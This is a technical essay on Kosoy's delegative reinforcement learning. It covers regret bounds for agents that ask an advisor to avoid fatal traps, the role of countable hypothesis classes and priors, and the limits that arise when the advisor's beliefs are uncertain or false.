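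Kosoy concedes that assuming the advisor in effect knows the true environment is unrealistic, but argues that the assumption can't simply be dropped, because without it the agent can again face a choice like the one between a and b. She aims to pass the designer's knowledge to the agent "without hand-crafting an elaborate prior", and extends the result to advisors who only have beliefs about the environment. In the three-button example, the designer doesn't have to write down that C is fatal but must be right that the advisor knows it, because an agent whose hypotheses all describe a competent advisor will also trust an incompetent one.

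## What a countable set of hypotheses contributes

In replying to Everitt, Kosoy named two conditions, a sufficiently rational advisor and a prior with countable support. The advisor provides knowledge of which actions are fatal, while countability is a more technical condition. The explicit policy with the delegation threshold handles only a finite set of hypotheses with equal prior probabilities. Two short propositions in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extend the result to countable sets and to every Bayes-optimal agent. Neither proposition involves an advisor, so both apply to learning agents in general.

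### From one good policy to every Bayes-optimal agent

Proposition 1 assumes a countable class that is learnable, so some family of policies has regret going to zero in every member. It implies that an agent that maximises expected value under any prior giving every member positive probability also has regret going to zero in every member.

In the proof, w_k is the prior probability of hypothesis k, and R_k is a policy's regret when k is true. The policy's average regret under the prior is the sum of w_k R_k over all hypotheses.

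We first show that the good family's averaged regret goes to zero. For any ε > 0, some finite group of hypotheses has total probability at least 1 − ε, because the probabilities add up to 1. The remaining hypotheses together add at most ε to the average, since no regret exceeds 1. Each regret in the finite group eventually stays below ε, and because the group is finite, there is a time after which all of them do. From then on, the averaged regret is at most 2ε.

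The Bayes-optimal agent's averaged regret is no larger than this. The best achievable value in each hypothesis is fixed, so maximising average value is the same as minimising averaged regret.

It remains to get from the average to a single hypothesis. No term in the sum is negative, so w_k R_k on its own can't exceed the whole sum. For the Bayes-optimal agent, therefore,

R_k ≤ (averaged regret) / w_k ≤ 2ε / w_k.

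The weight w_k stays the same as t grows, while ε can be as small as we like, so R_k goes to zero.

Suppose the averaged regret is 0.01. Then the regret under a hypothesis with prior probability 1/8 is at most 0.08. For a hypothesis with prior probability 1/100, the bound is 1, which is no restriction: an agent that does perfectly under every other hypothesis could lose everything under this one. When a longer planning scale reduces the averaged regret to 0.0001, the regret under this second hypothesis is at most 0.01.

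Kosoy's proof covers any agent whose expected value under the prior approaches the maximum as t grows, even if the agent isn't exactly Bayes-optimal. But the class must be learnable. In the example with the fatal actions a and b, the argument fails at the start, because no policy has an averaged regret below 1/2 when the two environments are equally likely. The class of all computable environments contains such pairs, so it isn't learnable, and the dogmatic prior doesn't contradict the proposition.

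This result predates the work on delegation. Hutter proved it in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) for an agent with a lifespan of m rounds. He calls a policy self-optimizing if its average reward approaches the best possible in every environment of the class as m grows, and he shows that the Bayes-optimal policy is self-optimizing whenever any policy is. If some policy comes within Δ(m) of the best total reward in every environment, the Bayes-optimal policy comes within Δ(m)/w, where w is the prior weight of the true environment.

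The designer has to fix the horizon in advance, as in Kosoy's version. Hutter regards this as a weakness and proves a second theorem that does not require a fixed horizon. Like asymptotic optimality, the second theorem compares the agent only with the best policy from its current position.

The second theorem divides by the probability that the agent currently gives the true environment. This probability changes with the evidence, but Hutter shows that with probability 1 it doesn't fall to zero, because the ratio of its starting value to its current value never rises on average. If it starts at 1/8, the chance that it ever falls below 1/800 is at most 1 per cent.

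*Exploration Potential* (Leike, 2016) uses the same division to measure how much exploring an agent still has to do. For each hypothesis, Leike takes the policy that would be best if it were true and measures how far the agent's estimate of that policy's value is from its value under the hypothesis. He then averages these errors, weighted by the agent's current probabilities. Dividing the average by the probability of the true hypothesis gives an upper bound on how much value the agent can be missing through lack of exploration. The agent can compute the average without knowing which hypothesis is true, but an agent that always takes the action it currently thinks best generally won't explore enough to bring the average to zero.

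### From finite sets to countable ones

A countable class is learnable if every finite subset of it is (Proposition 2). Suppose the hypotheses are numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on. For every n, some family of policies learns the first n hypotheses, so its regret is at most 1/n in each of them at every planning scale from some t_n upward. We can choose these t_n to increase without limit. At planning scale t, the combined agent uses the family for the largest n such that t_n is at most t.

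If hypothesis 7 is true, the agent has no guarantee until t reaches t_7. From then on its policy covers hypothesis 7, and by t_100 its regret is at most 0.01. The same holds for every other hypothesis on the list, although the guarantee starts later for those further down.

Since any subset of a learnable class is learnable, a countable class can fail to be learnable only if one of its finite subsets does. In the limit, a countably infinite class therefore poses no kind of danger that finite classes don't.

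In Kosoy's theorem, the advisor makes finite subsets of the hypotheses learnable. Kosoy's explicit policy for N hypotheses requires t > N³, because otherwise its cut-off of t^(-1/3) would discard hypotheses at their starting probability of 1/N. This limits it to 99 hypotheses at t = 10^6. Proposition 2 adds the remaining hypotheses as t grows, and Proposition 1 then replaces the explicit policy with any Bayes-optimal agent.

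### Two doors

The following example is not from Kosoy. Every round has a left door and a right door, one of which is fatal, and the advisor always takes the safe one. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each round it survives, minus a penalty of 0.1 if it asked the advisor. Without the penalty, it could keep asking forever without losing any reward. A hypothesis is an infinite sequence of safe doors, and the prior gives the hypotheses probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

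Suppose the agent keeps only the four hypotheses with a probability of at least 1/16:

| Hypothesis | Prior probability | Safe door |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | Left in every round |
| 2 | 1/4 | Left in odd rounds, right in even rounds |
| 3 | 1/8 | Right in every third round, left otherwise |
| 4 | 1/16 | Left for 999 rounds, then right for ever |

In round 1, left is safe under all four hypotheses, so the agent goes left without asking. In round 2, right is safe under hypothesis 2 and left is safe under the other three, so the agent asks. If the advisor goes left, that rules out hypothesis 2. In round 3 the agent asks again, and if the advisor goes left, that rules out hypothesis 3. The same door is then safe under hypotheses 1 and 4 until round 1000, when the agent asks for the third and last time.

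For any four sequences that include the true one, the agent never enters a trap and delegates at most three times. It asks only when the remaining hypotheses differ about the current round, so each answer eliminates at least one of them and never the true one. When they all give the same door, that door is safe. The agent can't know in advance when its last question will come.

If the truth is not among the four hypotheses, the agent gets no warning. It asks the advisor only when each door is safe under at least one remaining hypothesis, so the answer always agrees with at least one of them. Eventually the wrong door is safe under all the remaining hypotheses, and the agent takes it. The prior probability that the truth is not among the four is 1/16.

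The agent can reduce this chance by keeping more hypotheses as its planning scale grows. Suppose the cut-off is 1/√t, which is 1/16 at t = 256. At t = 10^6 the agent keeps nine hypotheses and asks at most eight times, and the chance that it has left out the truth is about 0.2 per cent. At t = 10^12 it keeps 19 and asks at most 18 times, and the chance is about two in a million. The chance is always below 2/√t, and the fees' share of the reward shrinks to zero as t grows, so the averaged regret goes to zero. Hypothesis n enters the kept set at t = 4^n and stays there, so the agent's regret also goes to zero under every hypothesis.

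If the prior instead has a fair coin decide the safe door in every round, its support is the uncountable set of all possible sequences. Each sequence has probability zero, so any cut-off above zero excludes them all. After any number of answers, the next safe door is still equally likely to be left or right, so the agent must ask in every round. Guessing would save a fee of 0.1 but carry a 50 per cent chance of death. The agent's regret therefore stays at 0.1 however large t is.

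How the prior distributes probability over the hypotheses matters, as well as how many there are. Suppose it gives equal probability to every sequence in which the safe door can be either one in each of the first 1000 rounds and is always the left one after that. There are 2^1000 such sequences, a finite number, yet for the first 1000 rounds the agent is in the same position as with the fair coin. If it plans about 100 rounds ahead, it is still paying for advice during nearly all of the period that matters to it. The fees become negligible only when t is far larger than 1000.

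### Slow learning of unlikely truths

Regret can go to zero in each member of a countable class without being small in all of them at once. One example is the class of all door sequences that are always left from some round on. This class is countable because a finite string describes each sequence, and it is learnable with the advisor's help. But it contains every possible beginning of every length, so at any fixed t, some members look like the fair coin over the whole period the agent cares about. No policy can therefore push regret much below 0.1 in all of them at that t.

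Statistical learning theory, which studies prediction from random examples, has a corresponding distinction. PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the standard definition of learnability, requires one learning rate for the whole class. As *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) explains, Benedek and Itai relaxed this to nonuniform learning, in which the rate may depend on which hypothesis is true. They proved that a class is learnable in this sense exactly when it is a countable union of VC classes. A VC class has a limit on how many points its hypotheses can label in every possible way. A single hypothesis forms a VC class, so every countable class is nonuniformly learnable.

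*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) finds it unclear whether nonuniform learnability is a useful notion. A designer relying on Proposition 1 has a practical version of this problem, because without knowing which hypothesis is true, they can't work out how large t must be before regret is small.

Low prior probability also does more harm in Kosoy's setting than in prediction. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) describes a bound for countable classes in which a hypothesis with probability P contributes a term ln(1/P), whereas Proposition 1 has a factor of 1/P. When P is 2^(-1000), ln(1/P) is about 693 and 1/P is about 10^301.

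The difference arises partly because a Bayes-optimal agent, unlike a predictor, may have to give up reward to get evidence, and it does so only if it expects the evidence to bring in more reward than it gives up. By one of Hutter's theorems, if another policy does worse than the Bayes-optimal one in only one environment, its gain in any other is at most that loss multiplied by the ratio of the first environment's prior probability to the other's. If the first has probability 1/2 and the other 1/1000, the ratio is 500. The Bayes-optimal agent may therefore accept a regret of 0.5 in the unlikely environment to avoid losing 0.001 in the likely one.

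Tiny probabilities are hard to avoid in a broad class. A countable set can contain every computable environment, since each program is a finite string. Hutter suggests giving each environment a weight of about 2^(-K), where K is the length in bits of its shortest program, so an environment that needs 1000 bits gets a weight of about 2^(-1000). In Kosoy's setting, the computable combinations of environment, rewards and advisor are also countable. However, the designer has to leave out those in which the advisor isn't β-rational, and no general procedure can tell from a program whether the advisor is β-rational.

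Learning can be slow even without such small probabilities or traps. Hutter considers environments with finitely many states where some policy visits every state again and again. An agent can act at random for about m^(2/3) of its m rounds, estimate how the environment works, and then follow the best policy for its estimate. Its loss per round is at most c × m^(-1/3), where c depends on the environment. With ten states, two actions and a smallest transition probability of 0.1, his argument only guarantees that random exploration produces a given transition about once in 10^14 rounds. Larger environments can be worse, and a countable class can include environments of every finite size.

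### When the truth is missing

Both propositions assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is in the class. Performance inside a class can be a poor guide to performance outside it. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example with bandits, environments where each observation depends only on that round's action. A policy takes the worse of two actions as long as the observations alternate perfectly between 0 and 1, then switches permanently to the better action once the pattern breaks. If the observations are fair coin flips, the policy takes the worse action for two rounds on average, and its regret goes to zero in every bandit. If the observations alternate forever, the environment isn't a bandit, and the policy never switches to the better action.

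No sensible designer would choose that policy, and a Bayes-optimal agent avoids some failures of this kind. If it knows that its actions don't affect its observations, and some hypothesis with positive probability allows every finite sequence of observations, it never takes an action that is worse than another whatever it observes. But the same post constructs a prior that makes an agent without this knowledge fail. The observations spell out a Morse code message promising a large reward for taking the worse action for a while. When the reward doesn't come, a new message promises a bigger one, and the agent complies again. Under the right prior, this continues for a fixed fraction of the agent's planning scale, even though none of its hypotheses contains a trap and the class is learnable.

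A larger class makes such failures less likely but can't rule them out, because an agent can't hold a complete model of a world that includes itself. A 2011 paper by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, which the post discusses, gives an encouraging result for pure prediction. It concerns Solomonoff induction, which puts a simplicity-weighted prior on computable sequences. If every even bit of a sequence is 1, Solomonoff induction comes to predict the even bits with near certainty, whatever pattern the odd bits follow, even an uncomputable one. It is less clear whether an agent that seeks reward under a similar prior would do as well, since a large possible reward can outweigh a nearly certain prediction.

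In episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (2022), Kosoy describes infra-Bayesianism as a response to non-realizability. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe a few regularities and leave everything else open, so it can be true without being a complete model of the world. The proofs of both propositions also work for countable sets of such hypotheses. The agent still needs at least one hypothesis that captures enough of what happens to it.

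### Uncountable classes

Countability isn't necessary for learning either. If a slot machine pays out with an unknown probability p, there is one hypothesis for each value of p between 0 and 1, so the set of hypotheses is uncountable. An agent with several such machines can play the one with the best average so far and try the others at ever longer intervals. It never identifies any p exactly, but it doesn't need to, because machines with payout probabilities of 0.7 and 0.7001 are worth almost the same.

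In *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?*, Lu (2023) studies a learner that sees a sequence of points and predicts a yes-or-no label for each before learning the answer. The learner aims to make only finitely many errors, with a limit that may depend on the true hypothesis. Earlier results guaranteed this for countable hypothesis classes. Lu proves that it is possible exactly when the class is a countable union of classes with finite Littlestone dimension, the smallest number of errors that a learner can guarantee not to exceed. Each class in the union can be uncountable.

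The learner runs one predictor for each class in the union. In each round, it follows the predictor with the smallest sum of errors so far and position on the list. It therefore stops following a predictor that keeps making errors, and follows one far down the list only after those above it have made enough errors. If the truth is in class number k, with dimension d, the learner makes at most (d + k)² errors in total. For example, if the truth is in the third class and that class has dimension 2, the learner makes at most 25 errors.

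With traps, a limit of 25 errors does not protect the agent, because the first error can be fatal. An advisor could make some of those errors harmless, but the step from the average to a single hypothesis may still fail. The two doors can illustrate this if the unknown is a number a between 0 and 1. In round n, the left door is fatal if a equals 1/n; otherwise the right door is fatal. An agent can learn this class by asking the advisor in the first √t rounds and then always going left. For every a, this strategy is safe once t is large enough, and the fees become a vanishing share of the total as t grows.

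If the agent has a uniform prior over a, the probability that a equals 1, 1/2, 1/3 or any other number of the form 1/n is zero, so a Bayes-optimal agent can go left in every round without ever asking. Its averaged regret is zero, but if a is 1, it dies in the first round at every planning scale. A Bayes-optimal agent can therefore fail to learn a learnable class. Proposition 1 fails here because it requires dividing by the prior weight of each hypothesis, and the weight of a = 1 is zero.

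In *Dimensional regret without resets*, Kosoy proves a regret bound for uncountable classes of environments with finitely many states and actions, where the agent is uncertain only about the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The policy is a form of Thompson sampling. The bound depends on several measures of the class's dimension instead of the number of states and actions. One is roughly the length of the longest sequence of situations in which a learner who knows the earlier ones well can still be wrong about each new one. Another measures how quickly the number of small regions needed to cover the class grows as the regions shrink.

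The theorem assumes that there are no traps. Kosoy points out that this condition is stronger than the one in her earlier work, which required only that an action not reduce long-term value on average. Here no possible outcome of an action may reduce it. Without a condition like this, nearly identical hypotheses can have very different values. Suppose an action pays 1 per round and leads to a trap with probability p each time. At t = 10^6, repeating it forever is worth 1 if p is 0 but only about 0.001 if p is 0.001. An agent on its own would need on the order of a thousand tries to tell these cases apart, and if p is 0.001, it would probably enter the trap while trying.

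The bound also limits only the regret averaged over the prior, so under a continuous prior it gives no guarantee for individual hypotheses. Kosoy wanted to extend the bound to agents with an advisor. She expected the stronger no-traps condition to become a stronger requirement on the advisor, and suggested looking for a proof that needs only the weaker condition.

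## How often the agent must ask in a finite environment

For the three buttons, the proof in the DIRL setting allowed up to 3.2 million delegations by an agent with a planning scale of a million rounds. In 2019, Kosoy proved a much smaller bound for environments with finitely many states and actions. It grows like t^(1/4) instead of t^(2/3), where t is the planning scale in rounds. When t is 10^8, this gives 100 delegations instead of about 215,000, leaving out the constants.

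The new setting is delegative reinforcement learning (DRL). Unlike in DIRL, the agent sees its rewards, and the advisor can be far less skilled as long as it never enters a trap.

### A sane advisor

The environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states, where the next-state probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Each state has a fixed reward between 0 and 1. The agent has N hypotheses with equal prior probability. Each hypothesis pairs a transition rule, which gives the next-state probabilities, with an advisor policy, which gives the probability that the advisor takes each action in each state. All N hypotheses agree on the rewards, so the agent knows each state's reward but not which transition rule or advisor policy is correct.

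To separate fatal mistakes from ordinary ones, Kosoy looks at what happens to an action's value as the discount factor gamma approaches 1. The planning scale is about 1/(1 - gamma) rounds, so it then grows without limit. A single lost reward then counts for nothing, while the loss from a trap stays as large as ever. An advisor is ε-sane if it meets two conditions in every state:

1. It only takes actions that preserve the highest long-run value available from that state.
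2. With probability greater than ε, it takes some action that is optimal for every gamma close enough to 1.

Suppose an advisor presses the good button 20 per cent of the time and the worthless one 80 per cent of the time, and never presses the fatal one. This advisor is 0.1-sane, but it isn't β-rational for any β, because the action a β-rational advisor takes most often must be optimal. The first condition of sanity is stricter than its DIRL counterpart, however, because it requires the probability of entering a trap to be exactly zero, while a β-rational advisor may enter one with some tiny probability.

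An agent that delegated in every round would survive, but with this advisor it would collect only a fifth of the reward. Kosoy makes the same point with slot machines. No choice of machine is fatal, so an advisor who picks machines at random is sane, but an agent that copies it forever has regret that doesn't shrink. The agent has to learn from the advisor which actions are safe, and then learn from the rewards which of them are good.

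### The algorithm

Kosoy's algorithm is a version of Thompson sampling with a safety test. It divides time into episodes of T rounds and works as follows:

1. At the start of an episode, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities. It plans to follow a policy that is optimal under that hypothesis, choosing one whose actions the hypothetical advisor takes with probability above ε.
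2. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis that still has positive probability. If the advisor has a positive probability of taking the action under all of them, the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates.
3. It updates its probabilities using the new state and, if it delegated, the advisor's action.
4. It sets any probability below a threshold η to zero and rescales the rest.

If the agent discards the hypothesis it is following, then for the rest of the episode it takes any action that passes the test, and delegates when no action passes.

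In the three-button example, the agent has six hypotheses, one for each way of assigning the roles. In each of them, the advisor presses the good button with probability 0.2 and the worthless one with probability 0.8. Suppose A is good, B is worthless and C is fatal. Whichever hypothesis the agent draws first, the button it wants to press is fatal under two of the others, so it delegates. The advisor will probably press B, which gives no reward. That leaves two hypotheses, one in which A is good and C is fatal, and one in which those roles are reversed. The best button under each is fatal under the other, so the agent keeps delegating until the advisor presses A.

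This takes five delegations on average, four of which bring no reward. From then on the agent presses A in every round. It has no chance of dying, and over 10^8 rounds it loses about four rounds' reward. In the DIRL version of this example, with hidden rewards and an advisor that barely preferred the good button, the agent delegated about 600 times and still had a 15 per cent chance of settling on the worthless button.

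If the advisor presses A first, the agent never learns which of the other two buttons is fatal. Two hypotheses remain, but under both of them A is the best choice and the advisor presses it.

### What the safety test uses

The agent runs the test in step 2 without contacting the advisor. As Kosoy explains in a note on the algorithm, the agent only looks up what each hypothesis predicts the advisor may do. It never works out which states are traps, and it has no list of them. If the advisor may take an action under every surviving hypothesis, then by the first condition of sanity the action preserves long-run value under all of them, so it is safe if any of them is true.

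The information about traps is in how the designer pairs transition rules with advisors to form hypotheses. Each rule determines which actions are fatal, and the advisor paired with it must avoid them. If the designer paired a rule under which A is fatal with an advisor who sometimes presses A, the test would allow A.

The test can also be too strict. An advisor may never press a harmless button because it has no reason to. The agent can't press that button on its own while it retains a hypothesis in which the advisor behaves this way. This caution is unnecessary, but it does limited harm. By the second condition, the advisor takes at least one optimal action with probability above ε in every state, so the agent can do well using only actions that the advisor might take.

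### Why the questions run out

Delegation is useful because the surviving hypotheses disagree about what the advisor will do. Suppose the agent wants to take action a and the test fails. Under the hypothesis the agent is following, the advisor takes a with probability above ε. The test failed because the advisor never takes a under another hypothesis. Both hypotheses have probability at least η, since the agent discards any below that, so it can expect to learn something whether or not the advisor takes a.

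To see how much, take ε = 0.1 and let m be the agent's overall probability that the advisor will take a, averaged over its hypotheses. Kosoy's proof distinguishes two cases, which for this ε divide at m = 0.037. If m is above that, the hypotheses that rule a out are far from the average prediction. If m is below it, the hypothesis the agent is following is far from the average, because it gives a a probability above 0.1. In both cases, hypotheses with a total probability of at least η differ from the average by at least 0.038 nats. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms; learning the result of a fair coin flip gives 0.69 nats.) The expected information from one delegation is therefore at least 0.038η. For general ε, the bound is

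η ln(1 + ε(1 - ε)^(1/ε - 1)),

which is about 0.37ηε when ε is small.

The same bound holds when the agent has discarded the hypothesis it was following. In that case, it delegates only if every action fails the test, so any action the advisor takes is impossible under hypotheses with a total probability of at least η.

As in DIRL, the agent starts with an uncertainty of ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order

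ln N / (ηε).

This limit covers the agent's entire run, however long that is. It depends on the planning scale only because a longer scale requires a smaller η.

For a planning scale of 10^8 rounds, two actions and ε = 0.1, Kosoy's choice of η is about 0.012 for two hypotheses and 0.0073 for ten. These values assume that ordinary mistakes cause no lasting loss, which the regret bound below includes as a separate quantity. With these values and the exact constant, the expected number of delegations is at most about 1,500 for two hypotheses and 8,400 for ten, or less than one round in 10,000 in both cases.

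The actual number of delegations can be far smaller than the bound of 1,500. In the pair of environments where either a or b is fatal, one is enough. The bound also covers cases where the advisor rarely takes the informative action and the hypotheses that disagree have probabilities close to η.

### The risk of discarding the truth

As in DIRL, the agent discards unlikely hypotheses so that they can't block an action indefinitely. This lets it take what Kosoy calls "calculated risks".

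The agent may discard the true hypothesis. The remaining hypotheses could then all allow an action that is fatal in the real environment, and the agent would take it without asking. Kosoy bounds the probability of discarding the true hypothesis as follows. If the agent's probabilities are correct given its prior and observations, a hypothesis to which it gives a probability below η is true less than a fraction η of the time. The agent can discard at most N - 1 of its N hypotheses, so the probability of ever discarding the true one is at most η(N - 1). For the values of η above, this bound is 1.2 per cent with two hypotheses and 6.5 per cent with ten.

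Once the agent sets a hypothesis's probability to zero, its beliefs no longer match the true Bayesian ones, but both the information argument and the bound on discarding rely on correct probabilities. Kosoy therefore first analyses an imaginary environment with an extra signal, which is silent until the true hypothesis's probability falls below the threshold and then identifies that hypothesis. While the signal is silent, the agent can correctly discard every hypothesis below the threshold, because the silence shows that it is false. The real environment has no such signal, but the two environments behave identically until the agent would discard the true hypothesis, so their results differ by at most an amount of order ηN.

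This risk is absent with the three buttons. Each hypothesis starts with probability 1/6, and the probability of the true one never falls, so any η below 1/6 is safe. The risk arises when noisy evidence can make a true hypothesis look very unlikely for a while.

### The regret bound

Regret averaged over the N hypotheses is at most a constant times the sum of four terms:

ηN + τ/T + √((1 - gamma) T ln N / η) + (1 - gamma) T ln N (1/ε + |A|) / η².

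|A| is the number of actions. The quantity τ measures how much an ordinary mistake can cost, in units of one round's reward, averaged over the hypotheses. Formally, it comes from the rate at which the best achievable value changes with gamma.

The first term covers the risk of discarding the true hypothesis. The second covers the loss from switching plans, because a new episode begins every T rounds and the previous one may have left the agent in an inconvenient state, though not a trap.

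The third term is the loss from following false hypotheses. It stays small because the agent loses reward only when the hypotheses predict different rewards, and observing the rewards then helps it identify the true hypothesis. The fourth term counts a whole episode's reward as lost for each delegation. It has an extra factor of 1/η because the agent may draw the true hypothesis with probability as low as η.

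Longer episodes reduce the second term but increase the third and fourth. A lower threshold reduces the first term but also increases the third and fourth. If η shrinks like (1 - gamma)^(1/4) and T grows like (1 - gamma)^(-1/4), all four terms shrink at the same rate. Kosoy's Corollary 1 states the result for each hypothesis separately:

regret < C × Ξ × (1 - gamma)^(1/4), where Ξ = [N^6 × ln N × (1/ε + |A|) × (τ + 1)]^(1/4).

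The paper doesn't specify the constant C. The corollary holds when 1 - gamma is small enough, as it is for all the figures below.

The table uses ε = 0.1, two actions and τ = 0. The pair of environments with the fatal actions a and b fits the first row because each of their states has a value of either 1 or 0, regardless of gamma.

| Number of hypotheses N | Ξ | Regret bound at 10^8 rounds, before C | Planning scale at which the bound is 0.1, before C |
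|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.8 | 0.048 | 5.3 million rounds |
| 10 | 72.5 | 0.725 | 2.8 × 10^11 rounds |
| 100 | about 2,730 | 27 | 5.5 × 10^17 rounds |

Regret can't exceed 1, so at 10^8 rounds the bound gives no information with a hundred hypotheses, and with ten it is informative only if C is below about 1.4. The planning scale in the last column grows with the fourth power of C, so if C were 10, every entry there would be 10,000 times larger.

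The bound grows quickly with N because of the factor N^6, which contributes N^(3/2) to Ξ after the fourth root. Part of this growth comes from moving from the average to a single hypothesis, which multiplies the bound by N. When N doubles, the planning scale has to grow more than 64-fold to keep the bound constant.

The remaining quantities matter less. *More Precise Regret Bound for DRL*, a February 2018 forerunner of the corollary, relates τ to how quickly the influence of the starting state fades under the optimal policy. If that influence falls by 1 per cent per round and the environment has no cycles, τ is at most about 200. A τ of 200 makes Ξ nearly four times as large as when τ is 0.

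DRL's bound on total regret grows like t^(3/4), which is worse than DIRL's t^(2/3) with a sufficiently rational advisor. In return, the DRL agent needs far fewer delegations and can learn from an advisor who mostly presses the worthless button.

### Counting hypotheses instead of states

Kosoy has explained that the DRL agent may act in a state it has never seen, provided it is confident enough that the advisor could take the same action there. An agent that stayed safe by repeating only actions it had seen the advisor take in exactly the same state would have to ask at least once in every state it visited.

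Suppose a plant has 1,000 rooms. Each room has a red valve and a blue valve, and turning one of them is fatal. The advisor always turns the safe one. The agent has two hypotheses: red is fatal in every room, or blue is fatal in every room. It asks in the first room and learns from the advisor's choice which valve is safe in the other 999.

Now suppose that the fatal valve may differ from room to room, with no pattern. The agent then has 2^1000 equally likely hypotheses and has to ask every time, as with the two doors that followed no pattern. Neither prior favours red over blue in any given room, but the prior in the first case includes the knowledge that the rooms are alike, which saves 999 questions.

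Kosoy's regret bound in Corollary 1 depends on the number of hypotheses, N. The number of states affects it only indirectly, for example if a larger environment has a larger τ or needs more hypotheses to describe it. In the plant with no pattern, this makes the bound much worse than linear in the number of states, since N^6 is 2^6000, although the agent needs only 1,000 delegations. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) states in its comparison of earlier work that Kosoy's bound grows linearly with the number of states, but Corollary 1 contains no such term. Kosoy leaves bounds in terms of states and actions to future work.

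Plaut and colleagues also point out that the agent has to compute its probabilities for all the hypotheses, which is intractable without strong assumptions. Here the assumption is that there are only finitely many of them. Even a finite number can be too large, since no computer could store a separate probability for each of 2^1000 hypotheses. (Their own algorithm limits the number of questions without using a prior at all.)

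### Infinitely many hypotheses

Corollary 1 can't be applied directly to an infinite set of hypotheses. For any fixed gamma, the bound goes to infinity as N does, and infinitely many hypotheses can't all have the same positive probability.

The theorem also requires gamma to be high enough that, under every hypothesis, the actions that are optimal in the long run are also optimal at that gamma. Suppose that under hypothesis k, the agent can get a slightly better reward forever by first going k rounds without reward. This is worthwhile only if the agent plans much further ahead than k rounds. If there is one such hypothesis for every k, no gamma below 1 is high enough for all of them.

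An agent can instead start with a few hypotheses and add more as its planning scale grows, as in Proposition 2. Under the formula for Ξ, with the values used in the table and C = 1, the bound stays below 1 for up to 12 hypotheses at 10^8 rounds, 52 at 10^12 and about 230 at 10^16. The number of hypotheses grows roughly like the sixth root of the planning scale. If the true hypothesis were in thousandth place on the list, the bound would guarantee nothing about it until about 10^20 rounds.

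Kosoy had already published a proof for countable sets of hypotheses in October 2017, in the post that introduced the sane advisor. The post proves a regret bound of order (1 - gamma)^(1/4) for finitely many hypotheses. A corollary states that a countable set is learnable if the advisor in each hypothesis is ε-sane for the same ε. Its one-line proof combines the finite theorem with Proposition 2. Each environment must have finitely many states, but there can be infinitely many environments, of any finite size.

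The theorem covers environments with traps, although Michael Cohen objected in a comment on the post that it seemed to apply only to ergodic environments, where the agent can always get back to any state. He pointed to a step in the proof that discards every state the agent can't reach from the starting state, which he thought might leave only one state. That step keeps any state the agent can reach from the start, even if the agent can't get back. In the environment where b is fatal, for example, the proof keeps the fatal state because the agent can reach it in one move, though it can never leave.

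The countable result shows that regret goes to zero under each hypothesis, but it doesn't give a rate. Proposition 1 extends this result to any Bayes-optimal agent whose prior gives every hypothesis positive probability. The limit on delegations doesn't extend to these agents in the same way. Delegating carries no penalty of its own in this setting, so a Bayes-optimal agent has no reason to avoid asking when the advisor's action would be as good as its own.

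Two later posts discuss the rate without establishing one. *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*, from November 2017, allows the environment to change as the planning scale grows. It notes that a version for countable sets exists, in which the environment's prior probability affects the regret bound, but it omits the details. Proposition 1 divides the averaged regret by the prior probability of the true hypothesis, which is harmless only while that probability stays fixed. If the nth environment in a sequence has a prior probability of 2^(-n) and the averaged regret falls only like n^(-1/4), the quotient grows without limit and the bound is useless.

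*More Precise Regret Bound for DRL* covers only a finite set of hypotheses with equal prior probabilities, and states that the result "can and should be extended" to unequal ones. The 2019 paper keeps the same restriction. Kosoy has since said that one can of course derive a version for countably many hypotheses, but neither the paper nor these posts derive its rate.

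## What the advisor must know, and where the guarantee fails

The β-rational advisor and the sane advisor both know how to avoid the traps in the true environment, whichever it is. Kosoy concedes in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this assumption is unrealistic, but the choice between a and b shows why the advisor needs some such knowledge. As she writes, "The prior knowledge you have about the universe caps the utility you can guarantee". She therefore adds two corollaries for advisors who have beliefs about the environment instead of knowledge.

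### Advisors who are unsure

Suppose the advisor has a reward function and assigns a probability ξ(k) to each environment k on a countable list. Kosoy now requires the advisor to be β-rational for the mixture of these environments, so its choices must be good given its beliefs. The agent knows neither the advisor's beliefs nor its reward function, but its prior gives positive probability to each of a countable set of pairs of beliefs and reward function. The agent also assumes that the advisor is calibrated, meaning that if the agent learned that the advisor's beliefs were ξ, it would adopt ξ as its own probabilities.

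Let U_k(π) be the expected utility of policy π in environment k under the advisor's reward function. Corollary 1 states that, for every combination in the prior, the difference

max over π of Σ ξ(k) U_k(π) - Σ ξ(k) U_k(agent)

goes to zero as the planning scale t grows. Judged by the advisor's beliefs, the agent eventually does about as well as any policy could.

The proof treats the mixture as a single environment in which k is drawn at random before the first round. The advisor knows everything about that environment except the outcome of the draw, so the main theorem applies to the countable set of mixtures.

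In another version of the example where either action a or action b is fatal, the advisor is either 90 per cent sure that it is a or 90 per cent sure that it is b. The agent gives each of these beliefs probability 1/2, so at first it considers a and b equally dangerous. It asks the advisor, who takes b. The agent is then about 90 per cent sure that a is fatal, and it takes b from then on. Asking again wouldn't make it any surer, because every answer comes from the same belief. Under the advisor's beliefs this policy has value 0.9, the highest possible, so the difference in Corollary 1 is zero. The agent still dies in one case out of ten. As with the fair coin that decided which action was fatal, moving the uncertainty into the environment removes the regret without making the agent any safer.

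Corollary 2 gives a stronger guarantee when the environments the advisor considers possible form a learnable class. The agent's regret then goes to zero in every one, including those the advisor thinks unlikely. For example, if the advisor is 90 per cent sure that the north road is faster than the south road, and neither is dangerous, the agent can drive both and find out. The corollary doesn't cover the choice between a and b, because that pair of environments isn't learnable.

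### A false belief that both share

Suppose the advisor is 99.9 per cent sure that action a is fatal, but the fatal action is really b. The advisor takes b, and an agent that trusts the advisor's calibration would do the same. This policy is worth 0.999 by the advisor's beliefs, but its regret in the true environment is 1.

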